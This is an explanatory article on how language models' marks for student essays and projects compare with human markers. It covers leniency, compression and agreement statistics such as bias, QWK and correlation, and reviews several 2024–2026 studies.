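# Leniency and grade inflation when language models assess student work

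## What does it mean for a marker to be lenient, and how is it measured?

A lenient marker gives systematically higher marks than a reference standard for the same work, and a severe marker gives lower ones. Education researchers have studied both tendencies in teachers and examiners for more than a century. The question has come back because teachers, universities and students now use large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write replies to instructions) to mark essays, exam answers and code, and to comment on drafts. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites national surveys in which 92% of UK undergraduates reported using generative AI and 88% reported using it to prepare assessed work.

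A language model that marks too generously could lead a student to think a weak draft is ready to hand in, or increase the number of top degrees awarded. One that marks too harshly could keep a good student off a course. Whether a study finds a model generous or harsh depends partly on the statistic it uses, because the same model can look generous by one measure and accurate by another.

A user gives a language model the student's work and some instructions, and the model returns a mark, written comments, or both. In March 2026, Corsi and colleagues had three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities, each assignment on its own. In every version of the instructions, which they published, they told the model that it was an experienced examiner at a named university and asked for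 a mark from 0 to 100. Some versions added a rubric, the university's written marking criteria and level descriptions. Some added the share of earlier work in each degree class, with or without a warning that language models tend to bunch their marks. The researchers also varied the procedure, asking the model to give a mark straight away, to judge each criterion first, or to choose a degree class and then a mark within it.

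This is zero-shot marking, which means asking a general-purpose model for a mark without training it on marked examples or showing it any. A lecturer who pastes an essay into a chatbot does the same. Unless the instructions include a rubric or past results, they don't specify what standard of work that department would give a 65.

### Leniency and its neighbours

A single generous mark may be a slip, so leniency shows only over many pieces of work. A marker who gives essay after essay five more marks than colleagues do is lenient. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) reports mixed findings on how stable leniency is in human examiners. Lunz and O'Neil followed examiners over ten years and found that most kept the same level of leniency from one session to the next, even after retraining. But Coffman and Kurfman found that markers of history papers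 were harsher on the second day than on the first.

Leniency can also come from what a marker looks for. *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement* (2024), from SEDA, a UK association for staff development in universities, describes a department in which some markers' grades tracked academic criteria, such as the use of contemporary theory, while others' tracked general criteria, such as writing and referencing. The second group tended to give higher marks. The external examiners, who check a department's standards from outside, did not notice these differences.

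Grade inflation is a rise in marks without a matching rise in the quality of the work. It is a change over time, so a marker who has always been lenient does not cause it. If a university replaced its examiners with a more lenient language model, marks would inflate once, in the year of the change, and then stay at the higher level.

Compression is the bunching of marks towards the middle of the scale. A marker who compresses is lenient to weak students and severe to strong ones, and the two errors can cancel out in the average mark.

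Halo is the spread of one overall impression into every sub-score. For example, if a rubric asks for separate scores on argument, use of sources and style, a marker who likes the prose may score the sources generously too. Halo is hard to detect because able students often deserve high scores on every criterion. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, therefore borrows a method from research on human raters, which is to fit a statistical model that accounts for the quality of each essay, the severity of each rater and the difficulty of each criterion, then check whether a rater's remaining errors are correlated across criteria. The result depends heavily on which raters the fit includes. The same human raters had remaining correlations of 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to people alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 when the fit included language models, so halo figures from different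 studies are not comparable.

Human markers can show leniency and halo effects together. *Leniency and halo effects in marking undergraduate short research projects* compares supervisors, who graded both the student's performance and the written report, with second markers, who graded only the report. The two groups' average scores for the report differed by about half a point on the grade scale. A supervisor's opinion of the student as a worker, which a second marker does not have, could influence the report grade.

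### Five essays and two markers

A small invented example shows how the measures differ. UK universities award a First for 70 and above, an upper second for 60 to 69, a lower second for 50 to 59 and a Third for 40 to 49. Five essays have human marks of 45, 55, 62, 68 and 75, with an average of 61. Marker A adds 8 to each mark. Marker B moves every mark towards 61, giving 61 + 0.3 × (human mark − 61).

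| Human mark | Marker A | Error | Marker B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (Third) | 53 (lower second) | +8 | 56.2 (lower second) | +11.2 |
| 55 (lower second) | 63 (upper second) | +8 | 59.2 (lower second) | +4.2 |
| 62 (upper second) | 70 (First) | +8 | 61.3 (upper second) | −0.7 |
| 68 (upper second) | 76 (First) | +8 | 63.1 (upper second) | −4.9 |
| 75 (First) | 83 (First) | +8 | 65.2 (upper second) | −9.8 |

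Signed bias is the average of machine mark minus human mark, so a positive figure means the machine is more lenient. Marker A has a bias of +8 and raises the number of Firsts from one to three. Marker B has a bias of zero, but it over-marks the weakest essay by 11.2, under-marks the best by 9.8 and awards no Firsts. A study that reported only signed bias would make Marker B look fair.

Mean absolute error averages the sizes of the errors and ignores their signs, so opposite errors cannot cancel. It is 8 for Marker A and about 6.2 for Marker B. Root mean squared error squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives extra weight to large errors. It is 8 for A and 7.3 for B. B is the more accurate marker by both measures.

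Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. The Pearson version measures how closely the pairs of marks follow a straight line, and the Spearman version compares only their rank order. Both markers score 1 on both versions, because adding a constant or shrinking the scale leaves the order and the straight line intact. Correlation therefore cannot detect leniency, as examination researchers have long complained. Sunkavalli's twelve models, for example, had similar correlations with human marks but differed in severity by as much as 219 points in 1,000. Grades can also change even when correlations are high. Meadows and Billington recount that when Taylor had moderators re-mark school coursework in 1992, the marks from pairs of moderators correlated at 0.87 or higher in English and mathematics, but about a fifth of the candidates would still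 have received a different grade.

Studies of machine marking usually report either a correlation or quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Corsi and colleagues give the formula:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

The indices i and j are positions in the ordered list of the K marks that occur. O is the share of essays that received mark i from one marker and mark j from the other. E is the share expected if the two sets of marks were paired at random. The weight w grows with the square of the gap between i and j. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

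With only five essays, it is simpler to measure gaps in marks than in list positions. Marker A's average squared gap from the human marks is 64. Across all 25 possible pairings of a human mark with one of A's marks, the average is 279.2, so QWK is 1 − 64/279.2, or 0.77. For Marker B the two figures are 52.7 and 117.3, and QWK is 0.55. B's marks are nearer to the human ones and B does better on mean absolute error, but A does better on QWK because it corrects for chance, and B's marks are so close to the middle that they would never be far off even if shuffled.

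Corsi and colleagues also report a normalised QWK, which divides QWK by the highest value the two sets of marks could reach if paired in rank order. Both markers score 1 on this measure because both rank the essays correctly. Like correlation, it measures only ranking and does not show leniency.

Adjacent agreement is the share of machine marks that fall within a set distance of the human mark, which is three marks in the study by Corsi and colleagues. None of Marker A's five marks fall within that distance, and one of Marker B's five does. How strict the test is depends on the scale. In the upper-second band, all three universities allow only 62, 65 and 68, so "within three marks" there means no more than one step away. Meadows and Billington warn that counting neighbouring scores as agreement can inflate the result on a four-point scale. Band agreement, the share of essays that the machine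 and the human place in the same degree class, is easier for students and staff to interpret. It is one in five for Marker A and three in five for Marker B.

The last measure is the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the machine's marks divided by that of the human marks. A ratio of 1 means the machine's marks are spread as widely as the human marks, and a ratio below 1 means they are closer together. A has a ratio of 1 and B has a ratio of 0.3.

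| Measure | Marker A | Marker B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed bias | +8.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean absolute error | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QWK | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Within three marks | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Same degree class | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Some studies instead report the slope of a line fitted to machine marks against human marks. This slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio, so for Marker B, whose correlation is 1, the slope and the ratio are both 0.3. A machine with a correlation of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.6 would have the same slope, though its marks would be spread twice as widely as B's and it would rank the essays much less accurately. A shallow slope may therefore reflect bunching, poor ranking or both.

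### How reliable is the human mark?

All these figures compare a machine with a human marker, and human markers disagree with each other. In 1912 Starch and Elliott sent copies of one English paper to 142 teachers, whose marks ranged from 50 to 98 out of 100. Experienced examiners disagree too. Brooks (2004), in *Double Marking Revisited*, reports an experiment in which Newstead and Dennis asked 14 experienced psychology examiners to mark the same six undergraduate scripts. One essay received 85, an excellent First, from one examiner and 50, on the border of a Third, from another.

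Markers do not always agree with themselves either. Meadows and Billington describe a study at California State University in which White slipped two essays into a large batch and had the same readers score them again a year later on a six-point scale. The second score matched the first in only 20% of cases.

Corsi and colleagues had a single moderated mark for each assignment, so they could not measure how closely human markers agreed on the same work and took their benchmarks from older studies. The two most relevant ranges in their background section are correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers on a UK psychology degree, and of 0.47 to 0.72 between pairs of markers who graded university exam answers blind. Both are worth tracing to their original sources, and Meadows and Billington's review can help with this.

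The first range comes from Dracup's 1997 analysis of a psychology degree. It covers only compulsory units, where each unit mark combined several pieces of assessment. Combining pieces lets random errors cancel, so two people would probably agree less when marking one essay than when marking a whole unit. On optional units with few students, the marks varied more, and some sets did not correlate significantly. Averaged across all units, first and second marks correlated at 0.93, which Dracup thought good enough for awarding degree classes.

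The second range, 0.47 to 0.72, comes from one year of a two-year study of an unidentified university examination, which Laming published in 1990. In the other year the correlations ran from 0.13 to 0.37, and Laming concluded that marking of that precision could not support the degree classes that candidates received. Corsi and colleagues quote only the better year, although they add that published coefficients span almost the full range. A correlation of 0.5 between a model and a human marker is therefore near the bottom of the usual benchmark, but well above the correlation between some pairs of human examiners.

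Agreement also depends on the subject and on how closely examiners follow a common marking scheme. Studies of physics and electronic engineering scripts in the 1970s usually found correlations of 0.9 or more, while examiners have always agreed least on essay questions. In the public collection of English-language student essays that Sunkavalli used, two trained raters' scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.77, and their average marks differed by only about 1% of the score range. So trained raters using the same guide can agree closely on the overall level of marks while still disagreeing about individual essays.

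Classical test theory, the oldest framework for this, treats a mark as a true score plus an error. The true score is the average a candidate would get over many repetitions of the assessment. If r is the reliability of the marks, the typical size of the error is √(1 − r) times their standard deviation. If marks have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.7, the typical error is about 5.5 marks, and roughly a third of true scores lie further than that from the mark awarded. An essay given a 68 could easily deserve a First. If the errors follow a normal curve, a machine that always returned the true score would still appear to be wrong by more than four marks on average when compared with the human marks.

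The same theory limits how closely a machine's marks can correlate with a human's. That limit is somewhat higher than the correlation between two human markers, which Corsi and colleagues call both a benchmark and a ceiling. A machine that returned true scores would correlate with a single human mark at the square root of that mark's reliability. If two equally reliable human markers correlate at 0.5, the limit is about 0.71. A machine can therefore agree with one examiner better than a second examiner does. On one of Sunkavalli's four sets of essays, the best model's agreement with an examiner was 0.69, against 0.62 for a second examiner.

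Researchers have long disputed whether all disagreement between markers counts as error. In 1949 Wiseman proposed adding up the marks of four independent readers. According to Brooks, he chose readers who each marked consistently but wanted them to differ from one another, because he thought each saw the composition from a different angle. Cox objected in 1967 that this was only a way to get the same mark every time. Pilliner replied two years later that the objection holds if consistent markers hardly agree with each other, but fails if they agree to a fair extent, because the total then expresses a real consensus. *AI in University Assessment*, the report for universities from OPRAISE, the project behind the study by Corsi and colleagues, similarly attributes much of the disagreement over long essays to legitimate differences in academic judgement. It uses the human mark as a benchmark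 because academic judgement is the accepted standard in higher education.

These doubts affect some measures more than others. Random human errors largely cancel over a few hundred essays, so they have little effect on signed bias. But they inflate the mean absolute error, lower correlation and QWK, and can make a machine look more compressed than it is, through regression to the mean. A tendency that all the human markers share does not cancel, however many essays a study includes. If a department marks three points harder than its peers, a machine that matches the peers will show a bias of +3 against that department's marks, and we can't tell from that figure whether the machine is lenient or the department is harsh.

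## Do language models give higher marks than human markers?

Some language models give higher marks than human markers, while others mark more harshly. Most reports of generous marking are based on samples of 20 to 186 essays and on models that newer versions have since replaced. The newest models in the published comparisons, from November 2026, all marked more harshly than people, but they were compared on a single set of student projects.

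### Reports of generous marking

Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) covers an experiment that Kay, Rutherford and colleagues describe in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026). They chose 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words from a pool of 450 at a UK university, to cover a wide range of marks. A single academic had marked each essay on seven criteria, which combine into a weighted overall mark. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant then marked the essays on the same criteria through the ordinary ChatGPT website, under four conditions. The average human mark was 66.1, and the models' averages differed from it as follows.

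| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric and a single essay | +1.2 (could be chance) | −3.6 |
| Rubric, with all the essays in one chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| Human marks as extra context | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| Human marks and feedback as extra context | +5.2 | +2 to +4 |

GPT-5.1 went from 3.6 marks below the human average to 7.3 above it when the essays followed one another in a single conversation. Kay and colleagues could not explain the rise. They suggest the model may have recalibrated as the essays accumulated, but they did not test whether the order of the essays affected the marks. The top row is closest to what happens when a student pastes one essay into ChatGPT, and neither version was reliably generous there.

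The averages for single criteria varied more. GPT-4o gave 16.1 more marks than the human markers for content when it had all the essays in one chat, and 8 fewer for presentation when it had them separately. On individual essays, the differences for organisation ranged from 37 marks fewer than the human marker to 40 more, the widest gap in the study. For overall marks, they ranged from 24 fewer to 21 more.

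An earlier comparison at the US Military Academy found a smaller effect that depended on the version of ChatGPT. In *Grading the Graders*, Wetzler, Cassidy and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4o mark 186 introductory psychology essays that eight instructors had already marked with the same detailed rubric. ChatGPT 3.5 gave an average mark of 87.5 out of 100, compared with 83.8 from the instructors. ChatGPT 4o's average was close to the instructors', but only because it marked writing more generously than they did and the introduction, analysis and application of theory more harshly.

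*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 67 master's essays in psychology at an Italian university. The human average was already high, at 26.34 out of 30. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average was 2.80 marks higher, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2.64, GPT-4's 1.38 and a DeepSeek model's 0.45, while a small Mistral model's was 0.71 lower. Claude marked each essay three times, and its average for every essay was between 28 and 30. Although DeepSeek's overall average was closest to the human one, its marks for individual essays had almost no correlation with the human marks.

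School teachers can be stricter than models too. In *Can AI grade your essays?*, Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 37 German teachers on 20 stories by pupils in Years 7 and 8, with about five teachers rating each story on a six-point scale. The teachers' average overall rating was 3.65, while GPT-4o averaged 4.34, OpenAI's o1 4.41 and the open model Mixtral 8x7B 4.60. The averages for GPT-3.5 (3.85) and Llama 3 70B (3.55) did not differ reliably from the teachers' average.

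GPT-4o and o1 gave higher marks than teachers mostly for content. For plot logic, o1 gave 5.19 and teachers gave 3.93. o1 gave lower marks than teachers for spelling and punctuation (2.91 compared with 3.43), but with only 20 stories, that difference could be due to chance.

Lundgren (2024), in *Large Language Models in Student Assessment*, found that GPT-4's leniency depended on its instructions. Teachers had given 60 political science master's essays from the University of Gothenburg an average of 4.95 on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4 gave the same essays an average of 5.60 when simply asked for a grade, and 5.03 when also given a grid of marking criteria. Two other prompts, which included example papers, produced averages of 5.30 and 5.17. None of the three fuller prompts produced an average reliably different from the teachers'. Lundgren concludes that changing the prompt did little for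 performance. That is true of agreement on individual essays, where the best result was an exact match on 35%, with the basic prompt, but the grid removed most of the gap in average marks.

### Reports of harsh marking

Reports of harsh marking go back as far as reports of lenient marking. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Kundu and Barbosa as reporting harsh marking and Seßler and colleagues as reporting lenient marking. After comparing 18 models, it attributes such reports to the particular models each team tested.

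In a larger, later comparison, *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), including Kundu and Barbosa, tested three generations of GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini, and three of Meta's Llama models. Some of the essays came from ASAP, a public collection of English essays by school pupils that dates from a 2012 competition. On one ASAP task, marked from 0 to 12, models from both families generally gave slightly lower marks than the human raters. On 1,917 essays by undergraduates learning English, Llama 2 gave higher marks than the human rater at most levels of quality, while the other five models marked some essays higher than the rater did and others lower.

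Sunkavalli provides the most detailed evidence of harsh marking. The August 2026 study covers 1,400 English essays from ASAP and 977 Portuguese essays that students wrote as practice for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Twelve models marked each Portuguese essay three times. Only eleven did the same for the English essays, because the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through.

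The ENEM prompt contained the official rubric, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The ASAP prompt contained a short version of the official guide and asked for one overall mark. The models had to answer in at most 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to discuss the essay before choosing a mark.

| Model | ENEM, points out of 1,000 | ASAP, % of the score range |
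|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | −18.4 |

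The figures are average differences from the human marks, and the ASAP figures are averaged over four essay sets. Only Llama 3.3 was lenient on ENEM, and no model was lenient on any of the ASAP sets. The twelve models' correlations with the ENEM marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

Marking this severe would change students' results. Sunkavalli took one ASAP set marked from 1 to 6, treated 4 as the pass mark and used one trained rater's marks as the standard. Between 11% and 86% of all essays passed by that standard but failed under the model, with a median of 66%. The figure for the other trained rater was 4%.

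The ENEM marks are a weaker reference than the name suggests because they come from public correction websites, not the exam itself. Students sent practice essays to these sites, whose evaluators applied the official rubric. The collection includes one set of scores for each essay, with no information about who awarded them or how many people did.

Sunkavalli uses the human average as the scale's zero point without claiming to know how accurate it is. Moving the zero point would not alter the 219-point gap between the most lenient and most severe models, but it could change which models count as lenient or severe. If the websites' evaluators were 60 points more generous than official examiners, five of the twelve models would count as lenient instead of one.

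The ASAP result is more reliable, because two trained raters marked every essay independently and were almost equally strict. But when Sunkavalli reworded the English guide, the models' ranking by severity changed considerably, so the ASAP column is weak evidence about which model is harshest.

The largest gaps between model and human marks come from the newest models. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares seven models with teaching assistants on student projects, using a 100-point rubric with 22 items. Six of the models marked 56 projects and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 50.

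| Model | Average difference | Correlation with teaching assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 0.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |

GPT-6 Sol's mean absolute error was 48.1, the same size as its average difference from the teaching assistants' marks. The two figures can match only if all the differences have the same sign, so it must have marked practically every project lower than the assistants did. Opus 5.5 was almost as severe, but its ranking of the projects agreed best with theirs. Haiku 4.5's average mark was closest to the assistants' average, but its ranking agreed least with theirs.

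The marking conditions may explain part of the models' severity. The models marked these projects without an execution report (a record of running the project's code), and their rubric differed slightly from the assistants'. A model that cannot confirm that a program works may withhold marks that an assistant would award.

### Models on both sides of the human mark

Models that mark the same work under the same instructions often differ in leniency about as much as the studies do. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compares three models with university instructors on 3,041 answers. On average, Qwen-flash marked 1.28 points higher than the instructors, DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 0.55 points lower, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was within 0.06 points. All three correlated with the instructors' marks at about 0.8, but a researcher who tested only one could have reported leniency, severity or no bias, depending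 on the model.

On school exams, language models' marks can differ slightly from human marks in either direction. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), two humans graded each essay on a scale of 0 to 27. The models that differed reliably from the graders gave higher marks, except that two Gemini models gave lower marks to the 9th-grade essays, though not to the 12th-grade ones.

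In medical assessments, language models have given average marks close to those of human markers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient*, 92 fourth-year medical students took a history from a simulated patient. DeepSeek-V3, using a prompt the researchers had calibrated beforehand, gave a median of 93 out of 100, while ten faculty members gave a median of 94.

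*Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders in Simulated General Surgery* reports a pilot in which six AI systems and three surgeons gave almost the same average ratings, 2.52 and 2.50 respectively, to answers in the style of an oral exam. Individual graders' averages ranged from 2.33 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 2.67 (Gemini 3 Pro) among the AI systems, and from 2.22 to 2.72 among the surgeons. The examinees were themselves language models, and each grader gave only 18 ratings.

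### Why the results clash

Model generation may explain part of the difference between results, since many of the generous ones come from GPT-4, GPT-4o and their contemporaries, and the harshest come from GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. But the same model can be lenient on one set of essays and harsh on another. ChatGPT 3.5 was lenient by 3.6 marks on the psychology essays at the US Military Academy. On ASAP, Mathew and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's marks were bunched at the low end of the scale, and on one task its average error was more than half the score range.

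Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in two of the comparisons where models marked harshly. It was the most severe of eleven models on ASAP but the least severe of seven on the data science projects. In the bioscience experiment, the average marks from GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 differed by 4.8 when the models received each essay separately. Putting all the essays in one chat changed GPT-5.1's average by 10.9 marks. Newer models may be harsher in general, but a fair test requires old and new models to mark the same work under the same conditions, and such tests have had mixed results so far.

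The marking scale affects how large a bias looks. To compare studies, one can express each difference as a share of the scale or divide it by the standard deviation of the human marks.

| Source | Model | Share of the scale | Human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaggioli and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +9% | +1.3 |
| Seßler and colleagues | o1 | +15% | +0.9 |
| Lundgren | GPT-4, basic prompt | +11% | +0.4 |
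| Sunkavalli, ENEM | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −19% | −1.1 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's leniency in Italy looks half as large as Claude Sonnet 4.6's severity in Brazil by the first measure, and slightly larger by the second. The Italian teachers gave marks only in a narrow band near the top of their scale, so a difference of 2.8 marks between students was large.

High human marks also limit how lenient a model can be. The Italian average was 3.66 marks below the maximum and more than 26 above the minimum. The medical students' median was 6 marks below the maximum and 94 above the minimum. Studies of courses that award high marks are therefore more likely to report extreme severity than extreme leniency. But a change of units cannot turn a positive difference into a negative one, so scale does not explain why some studies found models more lenient than human markers and others found them more severe.

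There is stronger evidence that rubrics affect leniency. Lundgren's grid of criteria cut GPT-4's leniency from 0.65 to 0.08 points. Seßler and colleagues told the models only that 1 meant a criterion was "not fulfilled at all" and 6 that it was completely accomplished, so the models had no description of what a 3 looks like for a 13-year-old.

To test the effect of the rubric's structure directly, Sunkavalli asked eleven models for one overall ENEM mark instead of five separate ones. Some became harsher and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks. But a detailed rubric does not guarantee strict marking. Gaggioli and colleagues described the levels of every criterion, and Claude 3.5 still gave nearly full marks to everyone. Their top level for coherence requires an essay to be "highly coherent and logically structured", and a model could easily place most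 master's students at that level.

Genre seems to matter less than the rubric. The German pupils wrote stories, and three of the five models were reliably more generous than their teachers. One of the ASAP sets also consists of long narratives, but all eleven of Sunkavalli's models marked it more harshly than the raters did, by between 1% and 25% of the range. On another ASAP set the gap was 24% to 39%. The type of writing may affect how severe a model is, but models can be either more generous or harsher than human markers on the same type.

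The answer also depends on how strict the human markers are, as the surgery pilot shows. All six AI systems gave lower average ratings than the most lenient surgeon and higher ones than the most severe. If the pilot had used only one of these two surgeons, the choice would have determined whether the AI systems appeared harsh or generous. Kay and colleagues had one human marker for each essay and acknowledge that a consensus mark would be a better comparison.

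Adding more human markers would not settle whether models are lenient if the humans all share a tendency, such as giving longer essays higher scores. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* found that human scores had a correlation of 0.73 with essay length, against a median of 0.42 for the 18 models. The typical model gave the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points more than the human raters did, and the longest fifth 0.78 points less. A model would therefore look lenient in a sample of short essays and severe in a sample of long ones, without any change in how it marks.

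The choice of sample can affect the average in the same way whenever a model compresses its marks. Sunkavalli and Kay and colleagues both selected essays to cover a range of marks, so neither average shows exactly what would happen with an ordinary class.

### How far the general claim holds

In many results for university essays, models from 2023 to 2025 gave higher marks than human markers, usually by between 1% and 11% of the scale. However, GPT-5.1 averaged 3.6 marks below the human markers on these essays. Nor does the pattern hold for language models in general, because most of the models that Sunkavalli tested, and all seven that marked the data science projects, were harsher than the human reference.

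The evidence on GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 is too narrow to show that language models generally give lower marks than human markers. It comes from one course, one group of teaching assistants and a comparison in which the models lacked the execution report. A lecturer who wants to know whether a model is lenient needs the signed difference between its marks and those of the department's own staff, using the department's rubric on the same work.

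## Is it weak work that gets marked too generously?

In a large comparison using university assignments, three models marked weak work much higher than examiners had, and First-class work much lower. Errors in the human marks probably explain part of this pattern, because they would make even a perfect marker seem generous to weak work and harsh on strong work. The pattern also doesn't appear everywhere. On one set of school narratives, the typical model was harshest on the weakest writers.

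### Opposite errors at the two ends of the scale

The comparison is the three-university study by Corsi and colleagues. OPRAISE also published a shorter report on it in May 2026. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, 125 students volunteered the 761 psychology assignments, which they had handed in between 2022 and 2025. The Cambridge assignments were exam essays, and most of the others were coursework. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose the most accurate instructions for each model, then measured errors on the other 608.

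| Examiners' mark | Average machine error |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

These errors largely cancel in the average. Each model's signed bias was slightly negative at every university, from −0.8 for Gemini 3 Flash at Nottingham to −4.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 at Cambridge.

The machine marks clustered around 61. Across the nine combinations of model and university, their standard deviation was 0.46 to 0.83 times that of the human marks. The slope of machine marks against human marks was 0.25 for GPT-5.4, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.30 for Claude, so when examiners placed two assignments ten marks apart, the models placed them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average. The marks bunched this way even though the chosen instructions gave every model the share of earlier work that had received each degree class, and GPT-5.4's instructions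 also included a warning against bunching.

The +11.6 figure for weak work is based on a narrower sample than the size of the study suggests. Only nine assignments from Cambridge and Nottingham had marks below 50, so the figure comes mostly from Manchester Metropolitan, where the models agreed least with examiners. There is more evidence on strong work. About a quarter of the Manchester Metropolitan assignments had received Firsts, and the three models' average mark for these was 13.8 points too low.

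By May the models had placed 63% of Cambridge assignments in the right degree class, 53% of Nottingham's and 35% of Manchester Metropolitan's, and the researchers suspected that compression also explained these differences. A university that gives many marks in the 60s will agree better with a marker that rarely leaves the 60s. But the full analysis found that the mix of grades accounted for only 0.4 marks of the 3.1-mark gap in mean absolute error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. Even for work that examiners had marked in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The study's data do not show whether the models read Manchester Metropolitan's assignments less well or the human marks there were harder to predict.

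### Errors that the models share

Universities often use a second marker to catch the first one's mistakes. Averaging marks from two models can help in the same way only if the models make different mistakes. Corsi and colleagues first checked that the errors were not random by having each model mark 165 assignments five times. The repeated marks were almost identical, and between 87% and 99% of assignments, depending on the model, stayed in the same degree class every time.

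They then compared the models with one another. All three gave a mark on the same side of the examiner's on 63.4% of assignments, against the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. That contrast overstates the problem, because all three errors are measured against the same human mark. If an examiner gave an essay ten marks too many, all three models would appear to have marked it too low.

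To allow for this, the researchers statistically removed the influence of the human mark. The correlations between the models' errors fell from 0.90–0.93 to 0.74–0.78, which is still high. However, the remaining correlation may not all come from error. If the models detected a strength that the examiner had missed, their marks would agree about that too, and three perfect markers would show a correlation of 1 on this test. The result shows that the models respond to something the human mark does not reflect, but it doesn't show whether that is a shared bias or real quality.

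Averaging the models' marks cannot undo compression, because the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. The combined marks had a slope of 0.27, in the middle of the three models' slopes. Their mean absolute error was 7.1 marks, against 7.2 to 7.4 for the single models, and they did not reach a reliably higher QWK than the best single model at any university. The advantage of averaging was that a department did not have to guess in advance which model would suit it best.

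Agreement between models is also a poor guide to whether a mark is right. The three models agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the examiners.

### How much comes from errors in the human marks?

The table of errors sorts assignments by the examiner's mark, and that mark contains error. Some essays in the "below 50" group belong there, but others deserved, say, 53 and got less because the examiner was strict or happened to misjudge them. A second marker who does not repeat those mistakes will give the group a higher average. The reverse happens among the Firsts. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it makes any independent marker look lenient on weak work and severe on strong work.

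Classical test theory shows how large the effect should be. The reliability r is the share of the variance in human marks that comes from true scores, so a marker who always gave the true score would have a spread ratio of √r and a slope of r. If r is 0.6, the ratio is about 0.77 and the slope is 0.6. The next table applies this to the UK study, where the human marks averaged about 63.4 and the combined machine marks averaged 60.9.

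| Examiner's mark | Error-free marker, apparent error | Combined models, error on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | +7.4 | +10.9 |
| 55 | +3.4 | +3.6 |
| 65 | −0.6 | −3.7 |
| 75 | −4.6 | −11.0 |

An error-free marker would appear to give the weakest essays more than seven marks too many. The models' marks differed from the human marks by more than such a marker's would, especially for strong work. Dividing the models' slope by the reliability of the human marks estimates how the models respond to true differences in quality. With a reliability of 0.6, the result is 0.45 (0.27/0.6), so a real difference of ten marks would become 4.5. Published correlations between psychology markers run from 0.47 to 0.93, and reliabilities in that range would give between 5.7 and 2.9 marks. Random human error could explain the whole pattern only if the reliability were as low as 0.27. The universities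 had moderated the marks, which should make so low a figure less likely.

The spread ratios are harder to interpret. If the human marks have a reliability of 0.6, human error alone cannot explain a ratio below 0.77. It could explain the lowest ratio, 0.46 for Gemini at Cambridge, only if the reliability were as low as 0.21. But a ratio above 0.77 does not rule out a fault in the model, because the model's own mistakes also spread out its marks. Claude's ratio at Nottingham was 0.83, but its marks there had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with the examiners' marks, so much of their spread was unrelated to the examiners' view of the work.

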